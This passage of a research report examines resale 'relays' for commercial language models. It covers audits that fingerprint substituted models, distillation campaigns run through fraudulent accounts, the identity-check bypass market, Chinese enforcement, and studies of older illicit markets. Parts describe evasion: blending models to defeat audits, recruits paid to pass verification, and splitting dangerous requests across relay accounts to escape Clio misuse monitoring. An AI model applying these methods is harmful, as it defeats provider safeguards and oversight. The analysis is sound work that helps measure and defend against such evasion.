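*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a CISPA study, is the best-known audit of what relays deliver. It calls the relays "shadow APIs". To find them, the team picked out 92 projects that used commercial language models from papers at two large AI conferences in 2024. The code of 21 of these projects sent requests to a relay. The team then searched other public code for those relays' addresses, which led to more papers and more relays, until it had 17 services that appeared in 187 papers.

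Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by about April 2026, some seven months after the study began, or roughly 4 percent a month. Zhang and colleagues don't know why they closed. In the earlier invented example of trade without courts, a seller with that risk of closure would still find honesty worthwhile.

Zhang and colleagues examined the ownership of all 17 services but tested the answers of only three, which they call A, E and H. They bought access to eight models from each, which gave them 24 endpoints (an endpoint is a connection to one model at one service). Eleven endpoints, or 45.83 percent, failed the identity check. People often report that the team audited all 17 services, and SOCRadar, for example, writes of "the 17 shadow APIs they audited". The confusion may arise because 11 is both the number of endpoints that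 failed and the number of services built on OneAPI and similar systems.

The audit covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but not Claude, the model that most of the Chinese relay customers described earlier wanted. Claude relays also commonly offer discounts of 85 percent, whereas among the audited services, A sold GPT-5 at the official price, E charged 29 percent less and H charged 9 percent more.

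### How fingerprinting works

Models have habits. Asked to pick a random number, one model may favour 7 and another 42. A fingerprint is a record of such habits, and an auditor can compare a relay's fingerprint with that of the model it claims to sell. Zhang and colleagues did this with a program called LLMmap:

1. The auditor sends a fixed set of questions to known models, through their official channels where necessary.
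2. The program converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. This database held 60 models.
3. The auditor sends the same questions to the relay and places its answers on the map.
4. The nearest known model is the match, and the distance shows how good the match is.
5. The endpoint fails if the nearest model is not the advertised one. It looks suspicious if the match is right but the distance is more than 1.25 times that of the official service.

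For GPT-5, the official service had a distance of 13.1, so the limit was 16.4. Service H narrowly passed with a distance of 16.2. Service A failed because its answers were closest to those of GLM-4, a small Chinese model, at a distance of 20.9. Three other endpoints matched GPT-5 but exceeded the limit.

The team also tested LLMmap on six endpoints it had set up with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed substitutes 5 percent of the time. At the 3 percent rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain the 11 that LLMmap flagged. But a commercial relay may add instructions or settings that the test endpoints lacked, which could raise the error rate.

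The 11 failures are a mixed group:

| Nearest match | Endpoints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5 sold as GPT-5-mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| A small model from another developer | 4 | Qwen2.5-7B sold as GPT-4o-mini; GLM-4 sold as GPT-5 |
| A different DeepSeek model | 3 | DeepSeek's ordinary model sold as its reasoning model |

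Only the second group clearly fits the usual picture of a relay swapping a good model for a cheap one, and two of its four cases are doubtful. At services A and E, the fingerprint of "GPT-5" best matched GLM-4, yet the model scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official results on a difficult mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues reply that a substitute can perform as well as the advertised model on standard tests. That is hard to believe here, because Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4, scored just 3 percent on the same competition. GLM-4 was the closest match in the database, but the match was not very close. The relay may have been using a strong model that the database lacked, or GPT-5 with hidden instructions that changed its style.

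The evidence against service H is stronger. The model it offered as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B and did much worse than the real GPT-4o-mini at competition mathematics.

### Different behaviour is not proof of substitution

The audit's fingerprint test identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays, but the relays' answers were much less accurate than those from Google's official service. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, the model answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official service and about 37 percent through the relays. The relays also scored more than 40 points lower on a set of legal questions.

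The customers got bad answers, but probably from the right model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A technical fault is also possible. On the medical questions, the three relays agreed with the official service almost equally often, in 49.57 to 49.65 percent of cases, which would be a strange coincidence if three operators had cut costs independently. They may have bought from the same supplier, or converting requests into Google's format may have cut off answers in the same way.

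A test can also miss a large drop in performance. A second test, which compares the overall spread of a relay's answers with that of the official service, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. But it found none for Gemini 2.5 Pro at service A on the mathematics competition, where the relay scored 40 points below the official service. In the trial with known models, this test missed about 19 percent of substitutions.

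A relay's answers can differ from the official ones because of hidden instructions, weaker reasoning settings, stored answers, shortened conversations or a different model. Finding a difference is enough for a customer who only wants to judge the quality of the service, but anyone accusing the operator of selling a false model has to rule out the other causes, which outsiders can rarely do.

### Later audits

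Newer methods make checks cheaper and more reliable. *KBF* (2026) tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge, because two models of different strength seldom know and misremember exactly the same ones. It detected all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints. That is a small sample, though, and a method that wrongly flags 17 percent of honest endpoints would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 16.

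In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each one. An audit with 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they calculated. They also found that changing a model's settings can trigger an alarm even when the model stays the same.

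A relay can make substitution harder to detect by mixing models. Suppose that, when asked to pick a number, the advertised model picks 7 in 60 percent of trials and a cheaper model does so in 20 percent. A relay that always uses the cheaper model will differ from the advertised model by 40 points. If it uses the cheaper model for only a quarter of requests, it will return 7 in 50 percent of trials, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. An auditor then needs many more requests to be sure.

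The most useful later audit for the trade in frontier models is *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026). Wu, Zhao and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could answer but cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each question five times and compared the results with those from the official service. They flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that size would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

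Zhang and colleagues found no connection between price and accuracy, and concluded that more expensive relays are not more faithful. But their 24 endpoints came from only three sellers, too few to support that conclusion. The later result suggests that price is some guide to faithfulness, though three of the ten cheap relays passed this first round.

In one of the worst cases, a relay's "Claude Opus 5" got 41 percent of the answers right, compared with 100 percent for the real model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six relays again looked wrong, three no longer did, and two looked wrong for the first time. One of those two had begun to give inconsistent answers about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, sometimes answering correctly and sometimes saying that it had not yet been awarded, perhaps because part of the relay's traffic was going to an older model.

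A relay that passes the test may still be cheating. In simulations where a relay replaced a quarter of Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, the test caught it only 4 percent of the time. When the relay replaced half the requests, the test caught it 78 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Three of them reported about 4,400 tokens for a question that the official service counted as 36. The relays may have added long hidden instructions or changed the count. The team could check the account balance at one of the five, and there the customer paid for the extra tokens. An extra 4,400 tokens would greatly increase the bill for a short question but add only about 4 percent to a coding request of 100,000 tokens.

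Wu and colleagues looked for malicious code or links in 3,332 answers and confirmed none. They could not test whether the relays kept copies of what customers sent.

### What a barred customer gets

The scan and the audits cover different relays. Team Cymru mostly found servers built to share paid AI subscriptions, which are not necessarily for Claude. Zhang and colleagues tested no Claude models, and Wu and colleagues chose English-language sellers that took credit cards or PayPal. Nobody has tested what a random sample of the 80,000 servers sells, so the share of Chinese customers who receive genuine Claude is unknown.

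However, barred users do gain access through relays. Thousands of addresses in China and Hong Kong were exchanging terabytes of data with relays, and some relays were connected directly to Anthropic. Traffic records can't show which Anthropic model a relay uses, or whether every customer's request goes to Anthropic. The audits suggest that many customers get a weaker model, get the right model with worse settings, or are billed for tokens they didn't send.

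The poor quality of some relays gives model companies only limited protection. In the first round, Wu and colleagues found no difference between the official Claude Opus 5 service and 12 of the 20 relays. A laboratory or criminal who picked three of those 20 at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 12. The odds may be worse on the Chinese market, but checking a relay costs a few cents, so a buyer could test more of them.

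## What changed when access rules were tightened

An audit shows what relays sold while the test ran. To find out whether a new rule made access scarcer or more expensive, someone would have to record prices, outages, sellers and closed accounts in the same way before and after the rule took effect. No such public data exist for any rule change since 2024. The public evidence is limited to scattered price reports, the companies' own counts of abuse and, for China, press stories about arrests.

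Better data would not be hard to collect. Public lists already rank relays by price and uptime, so saving them daily would show whether either changed after a new rule. Many relays sell several companies' models. If Claude's price rose after Anthropic tightened its checks, but the price of GPT models at the same relays did not, the checks would be the most likely cause.

### Company rules since 2024

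OpenAI acted first, when it began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. It had never officially offered its API there, but many developers used it anyway. Chinese model companies responded by offering free tokens to developers who moved to their services. Some developers probably switched for good, but there is no reliable count.

Determined users still gained access. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. This is weak evidence about ordinary programmers, because a regional block is least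 likely to stop an AI laboratory with its own engineers.

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 closed a different route, the API accounts of Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary that lost its account could give up Claude, ask a non-Chinese company to buy access for it, or use a relay. Large Chinese firms were reportedly still using Claude the following April. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the subsidiaries used Claude before the rule, so outsiders can't tell how much their use fell, if it fell at all. The rule may even have led some new customers to use relays.

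The photo-ID and selfie checks that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 had a more visible result, because account merchants could now sell verification. Qian wrote in May that agents were recruiting people in Africa and Latin America to pass such checks in person. By November, paying an Indonesian to pass them cost about $3 per account, including the recruiter's cut, and one online shop charged customers $20 for verification. Qian mentions a similar, earlier black market connected to Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that registers people by scanning their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

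A $20 verification fee adds little to a relay's costs. In the earlier example, an operator pays $200 for a subscription and sells $2,000 of usage, so each dollar of usage costs him 10 cents. Verification raises that to 11 cents. But if Anthropic closes the account after ten days, the cost rises to 33 cents, more than twice what relay customers usually pay. At these prices, verification matters less than how quickly Anthropic closes the account afterwards.

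Many users never face an identity check, because Anthropic asks for identification only when certain uses or warning signs trigger a request. Qian could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without being asked for identification.

### What happened to prices

If tighter rules made accounts harder to get, relay prices should have risen. The few published prices do not show a rise:

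| Period | Reported price of $1 of official usage | Rules by then |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 yuan, or about 15 cents (OpenAI models) | Before OpenAI's block |
| May 2026 | Usually 1 yuan, with a range of 10 to 30 cents | OpenAI's block, Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks |
| June 2026 | 3 and 7 cents in the cheapest offers | The same, plus China's official warning |
| July 2026 | About 2 cents in one large package | The same |

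The first figure comes from the blogger gogoduck912, the second from Qian and the last from Lenhard. The June offers come from 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), which interviewed relay operators. The operators quote prices as a "multiplier", so a customer offered 0.07 pays 7 percent of the official price.

These figures do not prove that prices fell, since the lowest offers are easier to notice than typical ones. They also come from different sellers and cover different models. Several things besides the rules could have kept prices down. One operator, whom the magazine calls Mo Li, said that nobody would buy from him unless he joined the price war, and that rivals were selling accounts built on free credits that they expected to last a single day. He estimated that opening a relay cost 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $300 to $760), so new sellers may have cut prices even as accounts became more expensive.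 Relays may also have kept prices low by selling more fake access.

The US order of June 2026 created an unusual chance to test whether relays were substituting other models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide from June 12 until the government lifted the order on June 30, so any relay that answered requests for Fable 5 in between was using some other model. An auditor could have caught those relays without fingerprinting, by checking which ones still offered Fable 5.

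### What Anthropic says it caught

Anthropic has published more about abuse of its service than about the effects of its rules. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect material for training their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

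| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, long tasks, reasoning by agents |

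DeepSeek, the best known of the first three, made less than one percent of their exchanges, and MiniMax made about four-fifths. The overall average of about 670 exchanges per account is misleading, because Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 each if there were fewer than 1,000 of them, as "hundreds" implies.

Anthropic says it linked the campaigns to the laboratories through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. For Moonshot, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with its public product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all the attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it did not release the underlying records.

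The laboratories used commercial relay networks, including the one with more than 20,000 accounts. These networks spread requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

MiniMax's campaign continued after Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic may have left accounts open for a while to see who was behind them. If so, the exchange count partly reflects that decision and is a poor measure of what Anthropic's defences could stop.

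The Alibaba campaign is the closest thing to a test of the April identity checks. It ran from April 22 to June 5, after Anthropic began the checks, and used about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined. That suggests the checks did not prevent large-scale access. But the operators may have opened many of the accounts before April, and Anthropic may never have asked most of them for identification. Even if it had checked all 25,000 accounts, the operators could have paid Indonesian recruits $3 per account to pass the checks. The total would have been $75,000, a small sum for Alibaba.

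Over those 45 days, the average account made about 26 exchanges a day. One programmer could easily do that, so a daily limit strict enough to stop these accounts would also hit many lawful customers. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as tens of thousands of slightly different prompts aimed at the same ability.

Relays can also move to whichever provider catches them least often. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make such sharing harder than it should be, and has asked Congress to help.

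### Detected abuse and total abuse

Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges used to distill Claude in its first disclosure and 28.8 million in its second. These figures include only the exchanges it detected, so the increase does not by itself show that distillation grew. Suppose laboratories made 40 million exchanges in the first period and Anthropic detected 40 percent of them, then laboratories made 36 million in the second and Anthropic detected 80 percent. Anthropic would report the same two figures, an 80 percent increase, although the actual number of exchanges had fallen by 10 percent.

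The disclosures also cover different companies and probably different lengths of time, and Anthropic gave no start date for the first three campaigns. Anthropic's counts show that its controls failed to keep out some large users, but not how many others stayed out, how many Anthropic failed to detect, or what share of relay traffic was distillation.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers, because it competes with the companies it accuses and its June letter asked Congress to penalise them and tighten their access to American chips. This doesn't justify dismissing the numbers, but it is a good reason for someone else to examine the account records.

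### Government warnings and Chinese replies

The White House made a similar accusation on April 23, 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote to federal agencies about foreign campaigns "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of also using jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

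Anthropic told the senators that Alibaba continued its campaign after this memo, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports. By Anthropic's dates, the campaign had started the day before the memo. The memo threatened Chinese companies with very little, so this does not show that they are impossible to deter. On April 22, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction companies responsible for such campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, but it was not yet law. The Commerce Department held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, Freifeld reports.

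On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming six companies, the four that Anthropic had accused plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies also described which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports.

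The late-2024 date matters for judging OpenAI's block because it means the alleged extraction was under way within months of it. It is hard to tell how far the advisory independently confirms Anthropic's claims. The agencies have their own intelligence sources, but Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so some of the evidence may be the same.

The agencies went further than Anthropic by calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Token counts can't establish that. It would take a comparison of models trained with and without the American models' answers, or internal records showing how much the companies relied on them.

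China's embassy called the White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported on the February claims. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not responded to the state-run Global Times. A company facing possible sanctions may have legal reasons to stay silent, so its silence is not an admission.

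The fullest Chinese reply came from outside the accused companies. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, so Tian's point does not settle the dispute, which is over whether these companies used false accounts to distill a competitor's model.

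### Arrests and inspections in China

Chinese authorities began acting against relays for their own reasons. On April 30, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against misconduct in AI services, according to Global Times. The Ministry of State Security (国家安全部) issued its warning about relays on June 8. Reports of inspections and police action continued through the summer.

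The best-documented arrest, that of the Shanghai operator held for 37 days, came before the campaign. The young man, who goes by Guapi, saw a forum post in late 2025 that promised 100,000 yuan a month from a relay built without writing code. He spent three days reading about it and a weekend setting it up. Monthly revenue grew from 3,000 yuan to more than 50,000 by the third month, so he quit his job, rented an office and hired a customer service worker, according to 脑极体's *AI中转站的生死一梦* (2026), published by the technology site TMTPost.

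He announced the closure of his relay in May 2026, when he was out on bail, so his 37-day detention must have begun by about April 24. TMTPost dates the arrest to May, but a 37-day detention starting on May 1 would have run into June. He had handed over his proceeds and expected a conviction and a fine. He also wrote that the relay had made no profit and that he could not refund his customers' credit.

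The arrest of one relay owner worried other operators. One of them, called Tang Ke in 中国新闻周刊, read about it and decided that the old way of working was probably finished. His supplier had also told him that it would now accept only resellers with a government licence for internet services. The licence requires, among other things, a registered company with at least 1 million yuan (about $150,000) in capital. Tang was building a new platform with officially authorised models, which he expected to cost more than relays that rely on free credits. The platform could not include Claude, because Anthropic authorises no sales in China.

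The ministry's June notice was milder than the arrest. In it, the ministry said that relays filled a gap in the market and advised people on how to use them more safely, such as by removing sensitive data and changing keys regularly. More Chinese developers were turning to relays at the time, according to Jiang (2026) in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, so growing demand could have hidden any effect of the warning on the number of users.

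By mid-August, TMTPost described operators lining up at police stations and deleting their social media accounts overnight. 田, in the Singapore commentary cited earlier, wrote that relays for foreign models were shrinking fast and that a business could suffer directly if the authorities questioned its relay, ordered changes or shut it down. Neither source gives a total for arrests or closures. Deleted accounts don't prove closures either, since an operator may be hiding from the police while his server keeps running.

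Team Cymru still found more than 10,000 relays when it scanned in late August, near the end of the four-month campaign. There is no comparable scan from the spring, so the number could have halved or doubled over the summer. But the August scan shows that police action had not come close to ending the trade.

### Whether customers moved to smaller relays

Customers might respond to closures by moving to smaller sellers that attract less attention. That would fit Qian's observation that a relay becomes more dangerous to run as it grows, but no published figures show this shift. The supplier's licence requirement instead favours larger registered companies. Both shifts could happen at once, with licensed firms selling authorised models and small relays selling Claude.

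A small relay is easy to open. 中国新闻周刊 mentions a factory worker who followed online instructions and was soon taking in between 1,000 and more than 10,000 yuan a day in customer deposits. If police close one relay, another worker with the same instructions can replace it within days, though winning customers' trust will take longer.

Customers who move from one relay to another are exposed to more dishonest operators. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student in California, told the magazine that her group had tested more than 400 relays and found that nine, or about 2 percent, inserted malicious code into their answers. At that rate, a programmer who has to try five new relays in a year, chosen at random, would have an 11 percent chance of using at least one malicious relay. Wu and colleagues did not confirm malicious code at any of their 20 relays, but a 2 percent rate would produce that result more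 than half the time.

田 lists other choices for developers, such as switching to Chinese models or getting access lawfully through a company abroad. Switching would count as a success for a ban meant to keep people in China from using American models, but it would also give Chinese model companies more customers, as OpenAI's block probably did in 2024.

### What companies and police can reach

A foreign model company and a Chinese police force see different parts of the same relay.

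| | Model company | Chinese authorities |
|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Requests, accounts and foreign payment cards | Operators in China, their WeChat and Alipay payments, marketplace listings |
| What they can do | Refuse a request, ask for identification, close accounts | Question or detain operators, take their proceeds, order sites to remove listings |
| What an operator loses | The accounts and any unused subscription | His business, his income and possibly his liberty |
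| Who is hard to reach | The operator and his customers | Operators abroad and foreign account merchants |

The police can impose a far larger loss, but only if they choose to. The ministry objected to fake models, malicious code and leaks of Chinese data, whereas Anthropic objects to the customers themselves. If inspections removed only the dishonest relays, barred users would find it easier to get genuine Claude. But if inspections made every operator fear closure, more of them might start cheating while they still could.

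Chinese criminal law may still help foreign companies indirectly. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told 中国新闻周刊 that a foreign platform's login checks, device recognition and address limits count as technical protections, and that operators who reverse-engineer their way past them might be guilty of intruding into a computer system. Mo Li, defending his own conduct, believes that sharing one account among dozens of people is legal, and that the operators at legal risk are those who disguise their requests, register accounts in bulk or use stolen cards. No court has yet ruled on Shao's view in a published relay case, but if he is right, each technical barrier Anthropic adds also increases the legal risk for people in China who bypass it.

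### What identity checks cost lawful users

Anthropic has not published how many people it asks for identification, how many refuse, or how many of those turn out to be lawful customers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50,000 of 10 million accounts belong to relays, and that Anthropic's warning signs flag 80 percent of relay accounts and 1 percent of the others. Anthropic would then ask 40,000 relay accounts and 99,500 honest users for identification, so about seven in ten requests would go to honest users.

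Most of those users would lose a few minutes and some privacy. If 3 percent had no suitable document or refused to send one, about 3,000 honest customers would lose access. The relays could get all 40,000 of their accounts past the check for $120,000, at the Indonesian rate of $3 each. The check would still be useful if it stopped relays that could not find recruits, or if Anthropic could recognise the same face on several accounts.

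Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because relays most often exploited those programmes to open false accounts. Checking these groups is more targeted than checking everyone, but it burdens the people the discounts were meant to help. A student at a small college or a researcher without a well-known employer will probably find it hardest to prove who they are.

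### Bans and the tracing of misuse

Qian argues that access bans also weaken safety monitoring, because programmers who use a relay don't leave Anthropic the name, payment record and request history that they would with their own accounts. She has the same concern about Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for misuse in patterns across many conversations. Clio has detected a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, but an attacker would be harder to detect if they split a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps and sent each through a different relay account.

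Anthropic said in its February disclosure that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, even though the laboratories had hidden behind relays. But each of those campaigns involved at least 150,000 exchanges, with repeated prompts and coordinated timing. A person who asks one dangerous question through a busy relay leaves far less evidence. Anthropic can still refuse the question based on its content, but it may be unable to identify the sender or block them afterwards.

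Anthropic also gives national security as its reason for refusing Chinese companies, and says that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. On that view, the ban is justified despite making tracing harder if it keeps enough capability away from Chinese laboratories and, through them, the Chinese military. The counts of detected exchanges aren't enough to judge this, because they don't measure how much those laboratories would have taken without the ban.

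Even if the ban were lifted, some customers would keep using relays. Customers like the entrepreneur with six or seven Max accounts would probably pay Anthropic directly, but those who use relays because they cost 15 cents on the dollar would have no reason to start paying full price. Anthropic would see the first group more clearly, but a malicious user could stay hidden among the second.

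## What studies of other illegal online markets found

Nobody has published a controlled study of what happens to relays when a provider or the police cut off something the relays need. Researchers have measured the effects of such interventions in older online trades, including counterfeit medicines, pirated software, fake Twitter accounts and drugs.

### Finding the scarce input

In several of these studies, researchers list everything the trade needs, count the suppliers of each input, and estimate how much time and money a seller would need to replace a supplier. The best target is the input with the fewest suppliers and the slowest replacement.

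*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, applied this method to goods advertised by spam email. From August to October 2010, the team collected almost a billion web addresses from spam and followed them to shops selling medicines, replica watches and software. It recorded who had registered and hosted each site, then placed more than 100 orders, each with a different prepaid Visa card. Bank records for 76 of the orders showed which bank had collected the payment for the shop.

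| Input | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar had almost 40 percent of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10 percent of the shops' web servers | Thousands of hosting companies, from about $30 a month |
| Payment | Three banks served over 95 percent of the advertised goods | At least five days, often weeks |
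| Physical goods | 13 suppliers | Probably easy |

The orders went through 13 banks and came from 13 suppliers, but the banks were harder to replace. Many factories in India could ship pills, while few banks would knowingly handle payments for them. The team kept ordering for four months after the study and found that many sellers had changed banks. Only one of the banks the sellers moved to was new to the researchers.

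The 95 percent is a share of spam volume, not of sales. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each shop by how heavily spammers advertised it, and assumed that shops run by the same business used the same bank. A shop with many customers but little advertising would get too little weight.

### Complaints to the card networks

A shop needs a merchant account at a bank to accept card payments. The bank is liable if customers demand refunds, so it commonly withholds 10 percent of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months. A shop that loses its account may lose this money too, in some cases over $1 million.

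In late 2011 brand owners began complaining to the card networks about shops that sold counterfeits. The networks could fine the shops' banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results in *Priceless*. They followed 40 sales programmes, which ran online shops and paid outside advertisers a commission. Over two years they completed 429 orders through 30 banks and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

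The team then checked what happened to its next order after an account went out of use. These percentages come from its counts:

| Next order | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
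| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly led to sellers losing their banks, but most medicine sellers found another bank. Medicine sellers who had received a complaint were no more likely to stop taking payments than those who had not. Software sellers who had received one did stop more often, but with only 16 accounts, the difference could be due to chance.

The sellers' statements are better evidence that the software campaign worked. One programme told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because one large software company pursued every programme and complained again each time a programme opened a new account. The complaints about medicines were less thorough.

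Sellers found ways to resist. Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, so two software programmes kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products. Another took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some medicine sellers asked new customers for identification to keep out investigators, but honest customers disliked this too. One advertiser said only about a tenth of his orders still went through.

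Payment pressure can also work against sellers who don't ship physical goods. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) studied services that charge a fee to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. It found that undermining the services' payment system could limit their operations and make accepting payments riskier.

### Closing millions of accounts at once

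In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) studied a market closer to the one that supplies relays. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. The median price was 4 cents, and merchants filled 90 percent of orders within three days.

The merchants used software to register accounts, which left patterns. One merchant's usernames, for example, combined the owner's first name with random letters and digits. The team used such patterns and details of how each account had signed up to find several million more accounts that the merchants had probably created. Twitter then closed an estimated 95 percent of the merchants' accounts.

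Right afterwards, the team ordered 14,067 more accounts, and Twitter had already suspended 90 percent of them when they arrived. Of the 6,879 accounts ordered two weeks later, 54 percent were suspended on arrival. Merchants barely changed their prices, but a buyer who paid 4 cents per account and got no replacements would have spent 40 cents per working account just after the closures and about 9 cents two weeks later.

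The closures did heavy damage because merchants held accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them and couldn't change how they had registered those accounts, though they could register new ones differently. Anthropic might similarly do more damage by closing all of a merchant's accounts at once than by closing each one as it finds it, but relays would keep using the accounts while Anthropic gathered evidence.

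The merchants were also less independent than they seemed. Accounts from one seller matched the patterns of accounts from nine others, which suggests that the sellers resold the same stock or used the same software. If Anthropic agreed to compare the registration records, a researcher could buy from all the sellers who offer help with Claude's identity checks and find out whether they also share suppliers. Thomas and colleagues limited their study to Twitter because they couldn't get permission from the other companies whose accounts were on sale.

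### Using prices to measure a defence

The price of a fake account shows roughly how much it costs to get past a company's checks. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. The email check therefore added 56 percent to the price, even though merchants could pass it easily.

When Google introduced phone checks, the price merchants charged for a thousand accounts rose from $30 to over $500, but it later fell to as little as $85. To find out why, Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, bought 4,695 accounts over ten months and examined 300,000 that Google had disabled. Merchants were using free internet phone numbers. They also used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, which the team suspected belonged to people paid to pass the checks. Prices across the market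 fell by 30 to 40 percent while this was happening, until Google penalised the phone carriers that merchants used most.

Google (2015) later said that studying how merchants registered accounts had helped it raise the accounts' black-market price by 30 to 40 percent. If this refers to the same episode, the price did not fully recover, because even a 40 percent rise after a 40 percent fall leaves it 16 percent below where it started.

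A falling price can be a sign that merchants have found a way around a check, even when the company is closing more accounts than ever. But prices also fall when demand drops or merchants compete harder, so it helps to record how long purchased accounts last. For example, if Google closed half of purchased accounts within a month, accounts bought for 8.5 cents each would cost 17 cents per account that survived the month.

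The same two measurements would help judge Anthropic's identity checks. One shop charged $20 for verification in November 2026, but that is a single price, and nobody has published how long the accounts it verified stayed open.

### Closing drug marketplaces

Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin (2015) studied 16 drug marketplaces on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides the location of its sites. They tracked the marketplaces for more than two years and used customer reviews to estimate sales. During that time, in October 2013, the FBI closed Silk Road, the best-known marketplace. Soska and Christin concluded that the trade as a whole was resilient both to police closures and to marketplace operators who ran off with customers' money.

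David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni (2017) studied Operation Onymous, in which police closed several illegal online marketplaces in November 2014. They found that the effects were limited and temporary. Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise, perhaps because the remaining dealers could easily sell more.

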